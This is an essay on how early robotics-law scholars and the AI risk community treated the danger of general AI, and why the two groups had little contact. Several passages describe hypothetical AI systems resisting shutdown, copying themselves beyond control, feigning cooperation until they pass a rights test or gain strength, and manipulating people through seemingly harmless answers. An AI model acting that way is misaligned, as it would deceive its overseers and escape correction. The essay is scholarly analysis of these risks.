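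Courts would have to judge these capacities mainly from behaviour, and Hubbard saw that people might judge badly. They might demand proof that no human could give, or be too generous, since people respond even to a robotic dog as if it were alive. If a machine committed a crime and had several identical copies, a court would also have to decide which of them to punish.

A more serious objection is that the machine would know what the test was for. A machine that wanted its freedom for a harmful purpose would have a strong reason to seem cooperative until it passed. The third capacity matters most for human safety, and it may also be the easiest to fake.

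In a section of the article called "The Dominant Species Problem", Hubbard wrote that a machine that passed the test could still threaten humanity's position, and that people might have to compete with such machines within fifty years. Even a kind superintelligence might leave humans living like the family dog, free to wander a large house and yard but no further.

He doubted that governments could prevent this. He expected AI to improve in small steps, each useful to somebody, with no obvious point at which to stop. He compared AI with human cloning, which nine out of ten Americans opposed. Even so, Congress could not agree on a law against cloning people, and the United Nations gave up on a worldwide treaty. There was far less agreement about AI. He wrote that hardly anyone apart from some specialists was seriously concerned about the lack of restrictions, and that by the time there was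 a consensus it might be too late.

He also didn't expect engineers to solve the problem. There seemed to be no way to program a machine never to become self-conscious, or to stay under human control if it did. A superintelligent machine would probably find a way to change its own programming before anyone noticed, and its desire to survive would then make it hard to contain or shut down. His sources included Bostrom's 1998 paper on superintelligence and a long 2001 proposal for "Friendly AI" by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

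He also answered people who thought there was nothing to worry about. Some said machines would lack the desire or ability to take over. He replied that this might be true of primitive machines, but people were unlikely to keep them primitive. Others thought humans would win a fight because evolution had made them tough, which he called "rather cold comfort". A third group expected humans to merge with machines. He pointed out that this would leave unenhanced people in a precarious position.

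These pages contain most of the argument that the AI risk community was making at the time. Their main weakness is that Hubbard tied the danger to self-consciousness. He thought a machine would resist being shut down because it was a self that wanted to live, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom argued that it would resist if it merely had a goal it could not reach once it was off. Someone who was sure that machines would never be conscious could therefore have dismissed Hubbard's warning, but would have needed a different reason to dismiss Omohundro's and Bostrom's.

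He did not propose a law to deal with the danger either. He concluded that people should recognise the rights of machines that passed his test and seek some form of peaceful coexistence. That may be the best available policy towards a machine that nobody can defeat, but it depends on the machine continuing to find coexistence worthwhile. He himself wrote that people's ability to limit the rights of such beings would depend on who had more power.

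Because of Hubbard's article, it is a slight exaggeration to say that robotics lawyers were silent about losing control of general AI. John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern, had also published an article on AI policy in 2010, but he did not belong to the We Robot circle. Hubbard did, and his article appeared a year before the first We Robot conference. The draft he sent to that conference was about liability for physical injuries.

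## What reasons did the lawyers give for leaving general AI out, and do they hold?

Calo cited Hubbard's article in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, in a footnote to the paragraph where he explained why he would not discuss machines as intelligent as people. That paragraph and the pages around it contain the fullest explanation in the field's main texts for leaving such machines out. Richards and Smart added another reason for caution with their warning against the android fallacy.

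By 2014, Calo had decided to leave out general AI. According to a summary of his draft on IEET, a website about the ethics of new technology, he avoided asking whether a robot could be conscious, reach human-level intelligence or count as a person. When Calo announced the draft that March, he admitted that he might have overstated the importance of robotics or misjudged its likely impact, but he did not mention the possibility that he had understated its importance.

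### The forecast

Calo doubted that AI would "approximate human intelligence in the foreseeable future" and said there were reasons to believe robots would "never think like people". He cited books from the 1980s by the philosophers Jerry Fodor and John Searle and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose. But a machine can outperform people without thinking like them, as chess programs do when they beat grandmasters.

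Searle's argument is about whether a program understands meaning, so it puts no limit on what a program can do. If the people outside his Chinese room asked the man inside how to make a poison, and his rule book was good enough, his answer would produce a working poison even though he didn't understand it.

Calo cited Penrose for the same doubt about meaning. Penrose also argued that human mathematical insight is more than computation. If he was right, that would limit what a program could achieve, but a program without that insight might still be better than people at running a company or breaking into computers.

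Fodor's doubt is about relevance, but it has implications for what a machine can do. He was discussing the frame problem, the problem of how a machine can tell which of its beliefs to reconsider when something changes. Suppose a household robot moves a cup of tea from a table to a shelf. It should now believe that the tea is on the shelf too, and perhaps that a child can no longer reach it. It can ignore the colour of the walls and the date of the French Revolution. People do this without effort, but a programmer has to find a way to make a machine do it. If the robot held a million beliefs and checked a thousand of them every second, it would need about 17 minutes to check them all after moving one cup.

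A machine that never solved this problem would be very bad at most human jobs, which would make it less dangerous. But Calo called Fodor's work contested and wrote only that AI "may never" solve the problem. Human brains solve it somehow, so a solution is possible in principle.

Calo also gave the three critics credit because AI had made so little progress in the decade or so after they wrote, a period known as the "AI winter". That slow progress shows that the methods of the time were poor, but it is weaker evidence about the learning systems of 2014, which Calo described with some enthusiasm. One robot had learned to flip pancakes by judging its own attempts, and a program called the Creativity Machine had reportedly invented a patentable toothbrush for Gillette. These were narrow tasks, but a machine that learns from its own results may not need a programmer to list in advance everything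 that matters, so learning was at least a possible way around the frame problem.

His forecast was nevertheless ordinary for the time. *We ask the experts*, published by the University of Cambridge in 2013, asked whether robots would take over the world. One answer was that it would be "highly ambitious" to expect a machine close to human creative intelligence within 50 years. Siegel (2014), in *Robots are not here to take your jobs*, quoted Calo as saying that robots were "about as smart as insects". The comparison was fair to how well most robots coped with an unfamiliar room, but it left out abilities that machines already had and insects lacked, such as playing chess and searching the web.

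In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and the community behind the proof checker Lean certified the proof. By then the best public models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Calo gave no date, but if the foreseeable future includes the dozen years after he wrote, he underestimated how close machines would come to human intelligence.

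His forecast would have been a poor reason to ignore the danger even if it had been right. The expert behind another of the Cambridge answers mocked believers in the "singularity" but still worried that computer networks might develop goals "contrary to human welfare". He wanted robots to remain "idiot savants" that could not outwit people.

Tort lawyers already had a way to assess unlikely disasters, because the negligence test multiplies the size of a harm by its probability. Suppose a lawyer in 2014 had put the chance of a catastrophe from general AI at 1 per cent and the damage at $10 trillion. The expected harm would be $100 billion, which would justify funding a few professors' research if there was any real chance that it would help. A lawyer who rejected those figures as guesses would have to defend a much lower guess. Calo did not try to do this, and he did not respond to Bostrom's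 argument until 2017.

### Conservative about robots, radical about law

Calo explained his method by contrasting himself with Herbert Simon, a founder of behavioural economics who had written about automation in the 1960s. Simon called himself "radical" about technology because he believed computers would one day do almost everything people can. He was "conservative" about the consequences, and thought even a heavily automated world might look much like his own and need no new economic theory.

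Calo expected robots to improve mostly as engineers solved known technical problems and prices fell, and he promised that his article would not mention HAL or C3PO. But he thought that even these modest robots would cause deep social and legal tensions, long before anything from science fiction arrived.

This was a sensible approach for his argument. He wanted to show that robots would force systematic changes in the law. If dull robots are enough to do that, even readers who think clever robots are a fantasy have to accept the conclusion.

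Calo could safely assume modest technology because he was arguing that robots required changes to the law, and if modest robots required them, more capable ones would too. The same assumption works badly when the subject is safety. Someone asking whether people could keep control of future machines would have had to consider the most capable machines that might plausibly be built, as the AI risk community did. That community was radical about both the technology and its consequences, a combination that neither Simon nor Calo considered.

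### The Copy or Vote Paradox

Calo's next reason was that conscious machines would raise problems "of entirely another order". He thought these problems were "vastly underappreciated", and he accused scholars who wrote about human-level AI of "cheating" because they tended to pick out one question they could handle and ignore the rest.

Calo's example begins with Boyle's machine, which says it is self-aware and asks not to be switched off. Calo imagines that it has also read *Skinner v. Oklahoma*, a 1942 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a law for sterilising repeat offenders and called procreation "one of the basic civil rights of man". The machine can reproduce only by copying itself, so it claims a right to make copies. The copies want Congress to count them when it shares out seats, and later they want to vote. Calo asks whether to take away the right to reproduce or the right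 to vote, because nobody could grant both to beings that can copy themselves without limit.

This would become a crisis within weeks. If every copy made one more copy each day, one machine would become about 134 million after 27 days, more than the number of Americans who voted in the 2012 presidential election. The copies would affect states' representation even before they could vote, because the Constitution divides House seats among the states by counting persons, including those too young to vote. If all the copies were on servers in Wyoming, one more day of doubling would entitle the state to nearly half the House.

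Lawmakers would have some options, but all have drawbacks. They could treat all the copies as one voter, but the copies would start to differ as soon as they had different experiences, and might soon disagree about whom to vote for. They could make each copy wait 18 years, as human children must, but a million copies made in one afternoon would all become eligible to vote at the same time. Limiting copying is probably the most workable option, since each existing machine would keep its vote. But someone would have to define a copy, count the copies and inspect the computers, and a machine that had won its freedom might object to the inspections.

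Calo was right that the questions are connected, and acting on a partial answer can be worse than having no answer. For example, a judge who read only Boyle might grant the machine its rights without noticing that it could then outvote everyone else.

Calo used this as a reason to study none of the questions, but it is a reason to study them together. Scholars normally start projects on problems they think are vastly underappreciated, and they have to divide large subjects into questions they can handle. Calo himself looked at one conflict, between copying and voting, and in a paragraph found a difficulty that Boyle's essay had missed. His argument counts against studying a single conflict this way, but doing so was productive.

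Calo's paradox also depends on a machine that is conscious and goes to court. If the machine copied itself onto other people's computers without asking, its owners could no longer stop it by unplugging one computer. Unlimited copying would give it power whether or not it was conscious or had a constitutional right to procreate. Calo had identified one of the properties that would make an advanced program hard to control, but he considered only its effect on elections.

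### Does the android fallacy apply?

Richards and Smart began with how metaphors affect judges. Their example, according to Jotwell, was the history of wiretapping. In 1928 the Supreme Court let federal agents tap telephones without a warrant because the agents had attached their equipment outside and entered nobody's home. The judges thought of a search as a physical intrusion, and that metaphor limited people's privacy on the telephone until 1967, when the Court abandoned it and protected private conversations themselves.

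Richards and Smart worried that lawmakers would think of robots as people. In an extract from their 2013 draft, they explained how this mistake arises. The same inputs always produce the same outputs, but in practice "the robot will never see exactly the same input twice". According to Open Rights Group's *A really fancy hammer with a gun*, Smart pointed out at the first We Robot that a half-degree change in temperature or a slight change in the light makes a situation new for a robot. A person who doesn't notice the change sees the robot behave differently in what seems to be the same room, and may conclude that it has a will of its own. A legislator who thinks this may blame the robot instead of its designers.

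The lawyers also warned against basing laws on a robot's form rather than its function. Suppose two care robots hand out pills, and one looks like a nurse while the other looks like a filing cabinet. If either robot gave someone the wrong pills, it would be hard to defend a law that held the cabinet's makers to a stricter standard because the nurse-like robot seemed to make its own decisions.

The android fallacy is the mistake of treating robots as "just like people". Warning against it is consistent with the AI risk community's argument and supports part of it. Sotala and Yampolskiy worried about machines that, unlike most people, would pursue a goal without being restrained by sympathy or common sense. Someone who assumes that a very capable machine will understand what its owners meant, and will care, also commits the android fallacy.

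Smart and Richards (2015) later defined the fallacy more broadly in *How the law will think about robots (and why you should care)*, a paper for a 2014 workshop. They described it as thinking of robots, however sophisticated, as anything other than "deterministic machines". A machine can be deterministic without being under its owner's control, though the word may suggest otherwise. A chess program, for example, can be deterministic and still beat the person who wrote it. The programmer could work out its next move only by doing the same calculation, which would take far too long by hand.

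Determinism doesn't clearly separate machines from people either. Human brains may be deterministic, and nobody thinks this makes people easy to control.

In *A Horse of a Different Color*, Calo quoted Richards and Smart's view that robots are tools and will remain so "for many years", "no different in essence than a hammer". At the 2012 conference, Smart called robots toasters and said they always would be. Comparing a robot to a hammer helps a court decide whether the robot or its owner should pay for a broken arm, but it is less helpful for thinking about control, because a hammer stops when the carpenter puts it down. Omohundro and Bostrom worried about machines that would keep working towards a goal after their owners wanted them to stop. Such a machine might still be a tool in the legal sense, so calling robots tools does not address this worry.

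"Always" is a much bigger claim than the cautious forecast "for many years", and the way robots worked in 2012 could not support it. In *Robots are not just tools*, Prescott (2017) made this objection to a set of British principles for robotics, which he thought were based too readily on the assumption that people knew the limits of future robots. The hammer is also a metaphor, and Richards and Smart had urged lawyers to be careful with metaphors.

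Calo did not fully agree with them. He expected the law to need a new category, halfway between person and object, because people react to robots as neither. But he agreed that pretending "contemporary robots" had intentions was misleading, and he criticised Chopra and White for proposing to treat software as if it had them. He thought this pretence sometimes helps the law achieve its aims and sometimes hinders it, and that Chopra and White had not explained how to tell when it would do either. His criticism was about existing machines and did not rule anything out for later ones.

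### Testing the definition on three machines

At the first We Robot, Smart distinguished robots from AI without a body by saying, "My iPad can't stab me in my bed." Calo's sense-think-act test is a more careful version of the same distinction. The table applies the test to a driverless car, a trading program and an imaginary superintelligence that can only answer questions.

| Machine | Senses | Processes | Acts directly | Robot? |
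|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car | The road and other traffic | Chooses a path | Steers and brakes | Yes |
| Trading program | Market data | Predicts prices | Buys and sells, but moves nothing physical | Borderline |
| Question-answering superintelligence | Typed questions | Works out answers | Only provides information | No |

The trading program is a borderline case because Calo treated acting as a matter of degree. In the fullest sense, he wrote, a robot is a physical object that can exert force. But he pointed out that people can also act by speaking, as when they agree to a contract aloud, and his projected figure does something similar when it orders takeaway food. Similarly, a program that sells a million shares changes who owns them without a human decision.

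Calo's article also covered software that did not pass the test, including trading programs and a Twitter account set up by the comedian Stephen Colbert. The account automatically put the names of Fox News presenters into film reviews, and one of its messages seemed to accuse a presenter of taking communion while drunk. A person who wrote that might be sued for libel, but nobody had chosen the words. Calo included the program, even though it had no body, because it raised the legal problem he was interested in.

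The question-answering system is the only one of the three that clearly fails the test. The AI risk community called such a system an "oracle" and debated whether it would be safer than a machine that could act for itself. Calo's distinction between informing and acting is also an old one in American law. Courts do not usually treat the information in a book as a product, so readers poisoned after trusting a mushroom encyclopedia cannot use product liability law against its publisher.

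Information can still do physical damage, as one of Calo's footnotes shows. A colleague of his in computer science dropped and broke his phone when a pest control company's advertisement showed a spider running across the screen. A superintelligent system would have far better ways of getting people to do things. It might answer a chemist's question with a recipe that had a second use only the system understood, and the chemist would make it. Calo also discussed 3D printers, which turn a file into an object, so a system might not need a chemist. Such a system would still fail his test, although its answers could be more dangerous than a driverless car.

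Balkin thought that lawyers should not rely on this kind of test at all. In *The Path of Robotics Law*, he pointed out that computers have always had bodies, and that a falling laptop can break someone's toe. Robots are new because their programming can cause harm as they interact with their surroundings, and programs can cause financial or emotional harm in the same way. He thought physical injury stood out to lawyers mainly because judges had already limited software companies' liability for purely financial losses. If courts had made those companies pay for such losses, lawyers might have seen less difference between a robot that injures someone and a trading program that loses someone's savings.

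He also objected to calling any feature of a technology "essential", because people keep finding new uses for it. Thirty years earlier, making calls away from home would have seemed the essential feature of a mobile phone. By 2015, people used their phones mainly for other things. On this view, lawyers who built a field around the robots of 2014 risked mistaking current features for permanent ones.

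Balkin theorized that people would substitute robots and AI systems for humans, but only for particular purposes. He called the machines "special-purpose human beings". An army might use robots to avoid soldiers' deaths, and a company might use them because they don't join unions. They might be better than people at a task because they are not fully human. A robot carer, for example, never gets tired of its patient. He added that people can become dependent on whatever serves them, and might hand over tasks they could no longer do themselves.

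This is close to Sotala and Yampolskiy's account of how people might lose control by delegating one decision after another. A general AI could substitute for people for all purposes, which would make the dependence much harder to reverse, but Balkin did not extend his theory that far. He agreed with Calo that self-conscious machines were a long way off, and thought the main task "at least at this early point in history" was to divide rights and duties among human beings. He ended by warning lawyers not to mistake vivid robot stories for knowledge of the future. That warning applies to people who dismiss a danger because it reminds them of *The Terminator* as well as to those who expect the film to come true.

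Balkin's example also shows that the definition of a robot did not keep general AI out. He put AI programs at the centre of the subject and included catastrophic harm without physical injury, but did not discuss a machine that nobody could stop.

### The case for starting with near problems

Calo had a better defence of his choice, although he made only part of it. He wrote that even existing robots raised "interesting and difficult challenges" for the law, and he thought earlier scholars had neglected most of them. In his view, discussions of robots and law usually dwelt on whether robots could be agents. Sam Lehman-Wilzig had compared robots with dangerous animals, slaves and children in 1981, and three decades later Calo still found the same comparisons in other people's work. Human-level machines might well have seemed overstudied to him, at least as possible holders of rights.

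Existing machines raised plenty of questions that lawyers could answer. In an English case from 1863, a barrel fell from a warehouse window and hit a man in the street. He did not have to prove that anyone had been careless, because barrels don't normally fall from warehouse windows unless someone has been. American courts still use this rule, for example when a patient is injured while unconscious. But the injured person has to show that the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the harm. Calo imagined a hospital where several robots help to diagnose and treat a patient. Control might be split among the hospital, the manufacturers and the programmers, or perhaps nobody would have it. A court could relax the requirement, and a law professor could help by explaining in advance why it should.

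Another of his examples came from the law of the sea. A ship has a right of passage through foreign waters partly because somebody on board answers to the country whose flag it flies. The maritime law scholar Craig Allen had asked whether a submarine that steers itself still has this right. China had reason to argue that it does not, because that could keep American underwater drones away from its coast. The question was narrow, but governments might soon need an answer.

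Work on such problems could also be tested. A scholar who proposed a rule for driverless cars in 2014 might see a state adopt it within a few years and find out whether it worked. Nobody could test a law on superintelligence in this way. With only a few dozen people in the field, it was reasonable for most of them to work on cars, drones and hospitals.

It is harder to justify leaving general AI to nobody, especially in a field whose founders prided themselves on starting early. Froomkin opened the first We Robot conference by arguing that cyberlaw had begun too late and that lawyers might get robots right if they started sooner. In his Jotwell review, Herbert Burkert called the enterprise "premature" and meant it as praise, because he thought lawyers had something like a duty to give advice before it was needed. On that reasoning, the distance of general AI did not justify ignoring it. Two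 papers on the subject would have taken up only about 6 per cent of the first three conference programmes.

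## Why did robotics lawyers and the AI risk community have so little contact?

Calo explained why he left out general AI, but most robotics lawyers never mentioned it. Their habits, colleagues and incentives may explain their silence better than Calo's arguments do. The AI risk community also did little to seek out lawyers. Nobody surveyed either group at the time, so the only way to test a possible cause is to work out what else would be true if it were right.

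### Who cited whom

None of the 298 footnotes in Calo's article on cyberlaw or the 47 in *The Path of Robotics Law* cites Bostrom, Yudkowsky or Omohundro. Calo cited the website Singularity Hub, but for a story about a robot learning to flip pancakes. He was one citation away from the literature on AI risk, because he cited Hubbard's article, which had cited both Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

The AI risk community rarely cited robotics lawyers either. Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey has 314 references, including seven works on the legal position of general AIs, among them Solum's article on trustees and a paper by Gabriel Hallevy on criminal liability. But it cites nothing by Froomkin, Kerr, Richards, Smart or Hubbard, who had built on the community's own work. For ideas about regulation, the survey drew on legal writers outside the We Robot circle: McGinnis, the judge Richard Posner, and Grant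 Wilson, who had published in an environmental law journal.

Calo cited three works that also appear in Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey, but for different purposes. The three are Solum's article, Lehman-Wilzig's article, and a 2009 paper by Yueh-Hsuan Weng and two colleagues on robots living among people. Calo used Lehman-Wilzig for a list of ways to assign blame, and praised Solum for doubting that software has intentions. He cited Weng for the point that people can train a robot to reach a goal instead of programming every movement. Sotala and Yampolskiy cited all three as work on how general AIs might fit into the law.

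This check covers only two law articles and one survey, which can't represent everyone in either group. Authors also cite only what they found useful, which may be much less than they read. Timing matters too, because *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, when Calo's draft was already circulating. Even Sotala and Yampolskiy wrote that they had no time to take proper account of the book. But Omohundro's paper on the drives of AI systems and Yudkowsky's best-known chapter had both been in print since 2008.

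### Why the lawyers worked on other things

The simplest explanation is that lawmakers wanted help with cars and drones. If so, the field's subjects should have changed with legislation, and to some extent they did. The number of We Robot papers on civilian drones rose from none to four as the FAA's deadline approached. By Calo's count, dozens of states had laws specific to robots. Clients were also interested. The largest labour law firm in the world had a practice group for robotics and AI, and Google had bought at least seven companies in the field. A professor who wrote about driverless cars could expect officials and companies to read the work.

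Demand probably affected who wrote about general AI. More lawyers took an interest once alarm about AI had spread and some people were calling on governments to regulate its development. One of them was Scherer, who wrote *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Demand does not explain everything the field published, though, since no legislature had asked for papers on sex robots or a robotic chief justice.

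A second explanation is that legal scholars start from doctrine. Balkin observed in *The Path of Robotics Law* that lawyers usually judge an invention by the doctrines they already know and the policy problems of the moment. He called the assumptions and standard examples they already have in mind the "scene of regulation", and they notice whatever upsets it. He thought emergence interests them because the law has no easy way to decide who is responsible for it. If the law had one, lawyers would not find emergence especially distinctive, however much it fascinated philosophers.

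Calo's test for whether a technology deserves its own field works similarly. He called a technology "exceptional" if bringing it into general use requires systematic changes to law or legal institutions to preserve or replace an existing balance of values. In one of his examples, the arrival of the railway arguably led courts to adopt negligence as a general measure of liability. A scholar using this method would find little to study in superintelligence, because there could be no cases about it until it existed, and by then the courts might be unable to do anything.

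Doctrine did not limit lawyers to real machines, since they wrote about Solum's trustee and Boyle's Hal. Legal method evidently allows imaginary machines, provided that they raise a question a court could answer. A court could decide whether Hal is a person, but not how to stop a machine that ignores judges. This is the best explanation on the lawyers' side, because it accounts for both what they wrote about human-level machines and what they left out.

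The field's origins in cyberlaw may have made robotics lawyers even more cautious. At an early cyberlaw conference in 1996, the judge Frank Easterbrook told his audience that their subject made no more sense than "the law of the horse". Many cases involve horse sales, injuries to horses or people kicked by them, he argued, but a student would learn more by studying contracts and torts. He also warned his audience that combining two fields they knew little about would give them the worst of both. Cyberlawyers responded by learning from engineers and working on practical problems, a habit that Calo called "interdisciplinary pragmatism" and wanted robotics lawyers to keep. Lawyers trained this way might well avoid general AI, since no engineer could show them a working example.

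If cyberlaw was responsible, the lawyers who wrote about catastrophe from general AI should have come from other fields, and they mostly did. Hubbard worked on torts, McGinnis was a constitutional lawyer, Posner was a judge known for applying economics to law, and Wilson wrote about international treaties. But four people are too few to prove much. Boyle, who made his name writing about the internet and intellectual property, was willing to imagine a human-level machine, though he was mainly interested in its rights.

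Companies had started to invest in general AI. In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London company that was trying to build it. Shane Legg, one of its founders, had earlier proposed an organisation that would pay several teams to work on safe general AI and stop funding those that made no progress. But DeepMind had no product on the roads or in the air, so a lawyer looking for the next driverless car could easily have overlooked it.

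### What the engineers told them

According to Calo, nearly as many roboticists as lawyers attended We Robot. The lawyers learned from them what machines could do. Roboticists who find it hard to make a robot pick up a cup have good reason to be sceptical of predictions about superintelligence. If the lawyers had consulted AI experts instead, they might have heard more about the danger of superintelligence.

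Robotics lawyers who asked AI researchers or philosophers about catastrophic risk would probably have been reassured. In 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the main American society for AI researchers, reported overall scepticism about such risk, although it thought more research would be valuable. Some philosophers were harsher. Daniel Dennett called worrying about the subject an "imprudent pastime", and Alfred Nordmann argued that ethical concern is a scarce resource that people should not devote to unlikely futures.

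Not all roboticists were sceptics. Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University, who had built robots for decades, expected humans to die out in competition with more efficient machines unless governments intervened. He suggested taxes to support the human population and laws requiring general AIs to be programmed to be safe and obedient. He made these proposals years before the first We Robot conference, but hardly any lawyers studied them.

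Calo presented his draft to computer scientists and engineers at the University of California, Berkeley. Stuart Russell taught there, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had its office in the same city, so distance does not explain why the two groups had so little contact.

The association with science fiction may also have put lawyers off. Boyle's readers and Rivard's fellow students had treated the subject as fantasy, and academics whose field already had to defend its existence had little to gain from more dismissal. If reputation was the main worry, scholars with secure jobs should have been more willing to take the risk. Posner, a federal judge, had his post for life, and Boyle, Hubbard and McGinnis were established professors, while Calo was still an assistant professor. But Balkin and Froomkin were established too, and they didn't write about the danger either. Fear of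 ridicule could therefore explain the silence of junior scholars much better than that of senior ones.

Calo ended his printed article by admitting that he might have underestimated how fast robotics would evolve. That admission didn't put his reputation at risk, but a whole article on what would follow if robotics evolved faster than he expected would have been riskier.

### A problem for programmers

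The AI risk community regarded the problem as mainly technical. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, says the purpose of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (originally called the Singularity Institute) was to make a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion less likely. Its researchers thought somebody had to work out how to give a machine safe goals, and that no statute could do this.

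In a chapter for an Oxford University Press book on global catastrophic risks, Yudkowsky (2008) sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. Some need everybody, and he considered those unworkable. Others need only a majority, as ordinary criminal law does, since a society can survive a few murderers if most people obey the law. A third kind needs only one group to do its work well. He thought even $100 million would be hard to raise, but vastly easier than global political change.

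The best kind of strategy depends on how much damage a single machine could do. Suppose 20 laboratories can build a superintelligence, and each has a 95 per cent chance of obeying a safety law. On average, 19 will obey, which would be an excellent result for a law on drones. But if the laboratories decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is only about 36 per cent, so the law will probably fail if one unsafe machine is enough to cause a catastrophe.

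Yudkowsky did think legislation could help if no single machine could do catastrophic damage. Governments could then require researchers to report their safety plans, or punish those whose machines caused harm. The second idea is close to what tort lawyers were studying. Hubbard and Vladeck could have told him much about when such penalties change a company's behaviour, but he expected machines to improve so abruptly that penalties would come too late.

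He may also have had little confidence in newcomers to the subject. An early draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006), opens by warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. The warning is sensible, but a community that takes it seriously will be slow to ask outsiders for help.

Bostrom saw a larger role for law. In *Superintelligence* he proposed a "common good principle" that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity. He suggested that researchers might adopt it voluntarily at first, and that governments could later write it into laws and treaties. This gave lawyers a goal to work towards, but Bostrom did not draft the legal rules himself.

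### Doubts about regulation

Members of the AI risk community disagreed about regulation, so a general rejection of it doesn't explain why they had so little contact with robotics lawyers. According to *Regulation and AI Risk*, a page on LessWrong, a forum where many of them wrote, several authors had called for rules on AI research but were "vague on the details".

The legal writers made more specific proposals. Posner wanted a federal board to review dangerous research and forbid any project that put human survival at undue risk, a power that Calo did not want to give his robotics commission. Wilson proposed a treaty with a panel of experts. If the panel found a "reasonable level of concern" about a line of research, states would have to regulate or even suspend it. McGinnis, by contrast, thought the government should fund safety research and otherwise not intervene.

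Sotala and Yampolskiy collected the objections to such plans. Every capable country would have to take part, and a country that held back might encourage its rivals to go faster. General AI would also be easier to develop in secret than nuclear weapons, which need large factories. Researchers who thought the rules foolish might follow their wording but ignore their purpose. Despite these objections, Sotala and Yampolskiy were "generally supportive" of regulation, because they considered an arms race one of the worst possible outcomes.

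Robotics lawyers would have recognized one of these objections. The AI developer Ben Goertzel and his co-author Joel Pitt argued that no clear line separates narrow AI from general AI, that attempts to draw one had failed, and that governments were therefore unlikely to regulate. Nevada's legislators had the same trouble defining driverless cars and had to replace their first definition. General AI is harder to define than a driverless car, but the lawyers knew from experience that a bad definition can sometimes be replaced.

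Some members of the community thought that law could do more than slow research down. The economist Robin Hanson argued that people should worry less about machines' goals and more about whether they obey the law. If general AIs respected property rights, humans could live on their savings while the machines did the work. He pointed out that young people could in principle band together and rob the old, but generally don't.

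Sotala and Yampolskiy replied with the example of British working horses. Britain had 3.25 million of them in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924, after the internal combustion engine had spread. Employers would have kept every horse at a low enough wage, but that wage did not cover the cost of feed. Unlike horses, humans have savings, but a much cleverer trading partner might talk them out of those savings through a series of bad bargains without breaking the rules of property.

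Sotala and Yampolskiy doubted that humans could enforce laws against machines more powerful than themselves. This problem would affect property law as well as the rules that let courts cancel contracts obtained by fraud or undue pressure, and the consumer laws that restrict what companies may sell. They thought only safe general AIs could police the unsafe ones, so people would first have to learn how to build safe ones. They concluded that researchers should work on that problem before trying to fit machines into society, which implies that lawyers would become useful only after the engineers had succeeded.

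This reasoning is sound if machines overtake people suddenly. But if the change takes decades, as they accepted it might, the law would affect who builds the machines and with what precautions long before any machine could overpower the police.

### Separate publications and separate recruits

The community also published much of its work where lawyers would not come across it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) itself. Other important arguments appeared in blog posts or in conference volumes on general AI, and even Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey came out in a physics journal. Legal scholars tend to search databases of law reviews. Calo, for example, searched Westlaw to measure the influence of the cyberlaw slogan "code is law".

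This probably slowed contact, but it can't have prevented it, because a lawyer who looked for the material could find it quickly. Yudkowsky's chapter and Bostrom's book both came from Oxford University Press, and McGinnis's article was in a law review. Hubbard found the older papers by Bostrom and Yudkowsky before robotics lawyers had a conference where they could discuss them.

Few lawyers joined the community's organisations. One exception was Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who had attended law school at New York University and wrote about arms control for general AI. He suggested that machines could serve as treaty inspectors. A country might let such an inspector examine its military secrets if the inspector could report only treaty violations. This proposal addressed an old problem in arms control, but it concerned agreements between states,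 while the robotics lawyers mostly studied disputes between companies and the people their products injured.

If a technical view of the problem had kept lawyers away, the AI risk community should have become more interested in law as it came to see policy as important, and this is roughly what happened. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, first drafted in 2016, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) asked what would be distinctive about governing superintelligence and which considerations policymakers should therefore give extra weight.

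### Near-term and long-term AI

Later writers saw this gap as part of a wider split among people concerned about AI. Seth Baum called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" in a 2018 paper, and argued that they could cooperate on research and policies that would make any kind of AI better for society. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge also thought the division was a mistake, and wrote in a 2019 article that the two sets of concerns are connected because decisions about current systems can affect how people manage later ones.

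Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued in 2020 that the terms "near-term" and "long-term" conflate four separate differences. People may disagree about how advanced an AI to study, how far ahead to look, how much uncertainty to accept, and how extreme a harm to consider. Someone can be cautious on one of these questions and adventurous on another.

At We Robot, robotics lawyers debated autonomous weapons that might be decades away and whose behaviour nobody could predict, so they could tolerate long timelines and uncertainty. They rarely discussed harm so extreme that courts and governments might not survive it. The scale of that harm may have put them off, or the lack of any legal doctrine about it. It is hard to tell which, because general AI differed from weapons in both respects.

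### The people who crossed over

A few people worked on both subjects. Hall had written a book about the ethics of advanced machines before he spoke at the first We Robot. Weng and his colleagues proposed a "legal machine language", in which engineers would build legal limits into a robot's software. The proposal was relevant to the AI risk community's central problem, how to make a machine respect human rules, but Sotala and Yampolskiy classified it under law, and Calo cited Weng only on training.

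John Danaher, a legal academic in Ireland, wrote the IEET summary of Calo's draft in November 2014. He called the questions about consciousness and human-level intelligence "fascinating" but, like Calo, left them aside. Around the same time, he was writing about Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He was troubled by its suggestion that a machine might behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending, because good behaviour would then be no evidence of safety. Danaher compared this with the religious argument that God may have hidden reasons for allowing evil, which also makes it hard to learn from observation. He knew both literatures well, but he treated robotics law as law and AI risk as philosophy.

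Asaro came closest to connecting robotics law with AI risk. The Future of Life Institute, an AI risk organisation, funded his 2016 paper on liability. He wrote that human control over a technology acts as both a "kill switch", because a person can stop the machine, and a "policy lever", because the law can put pressure on whoever is responsible for it. He expected both to weaken as machines became more autonomous, and he wanted people to study them together.

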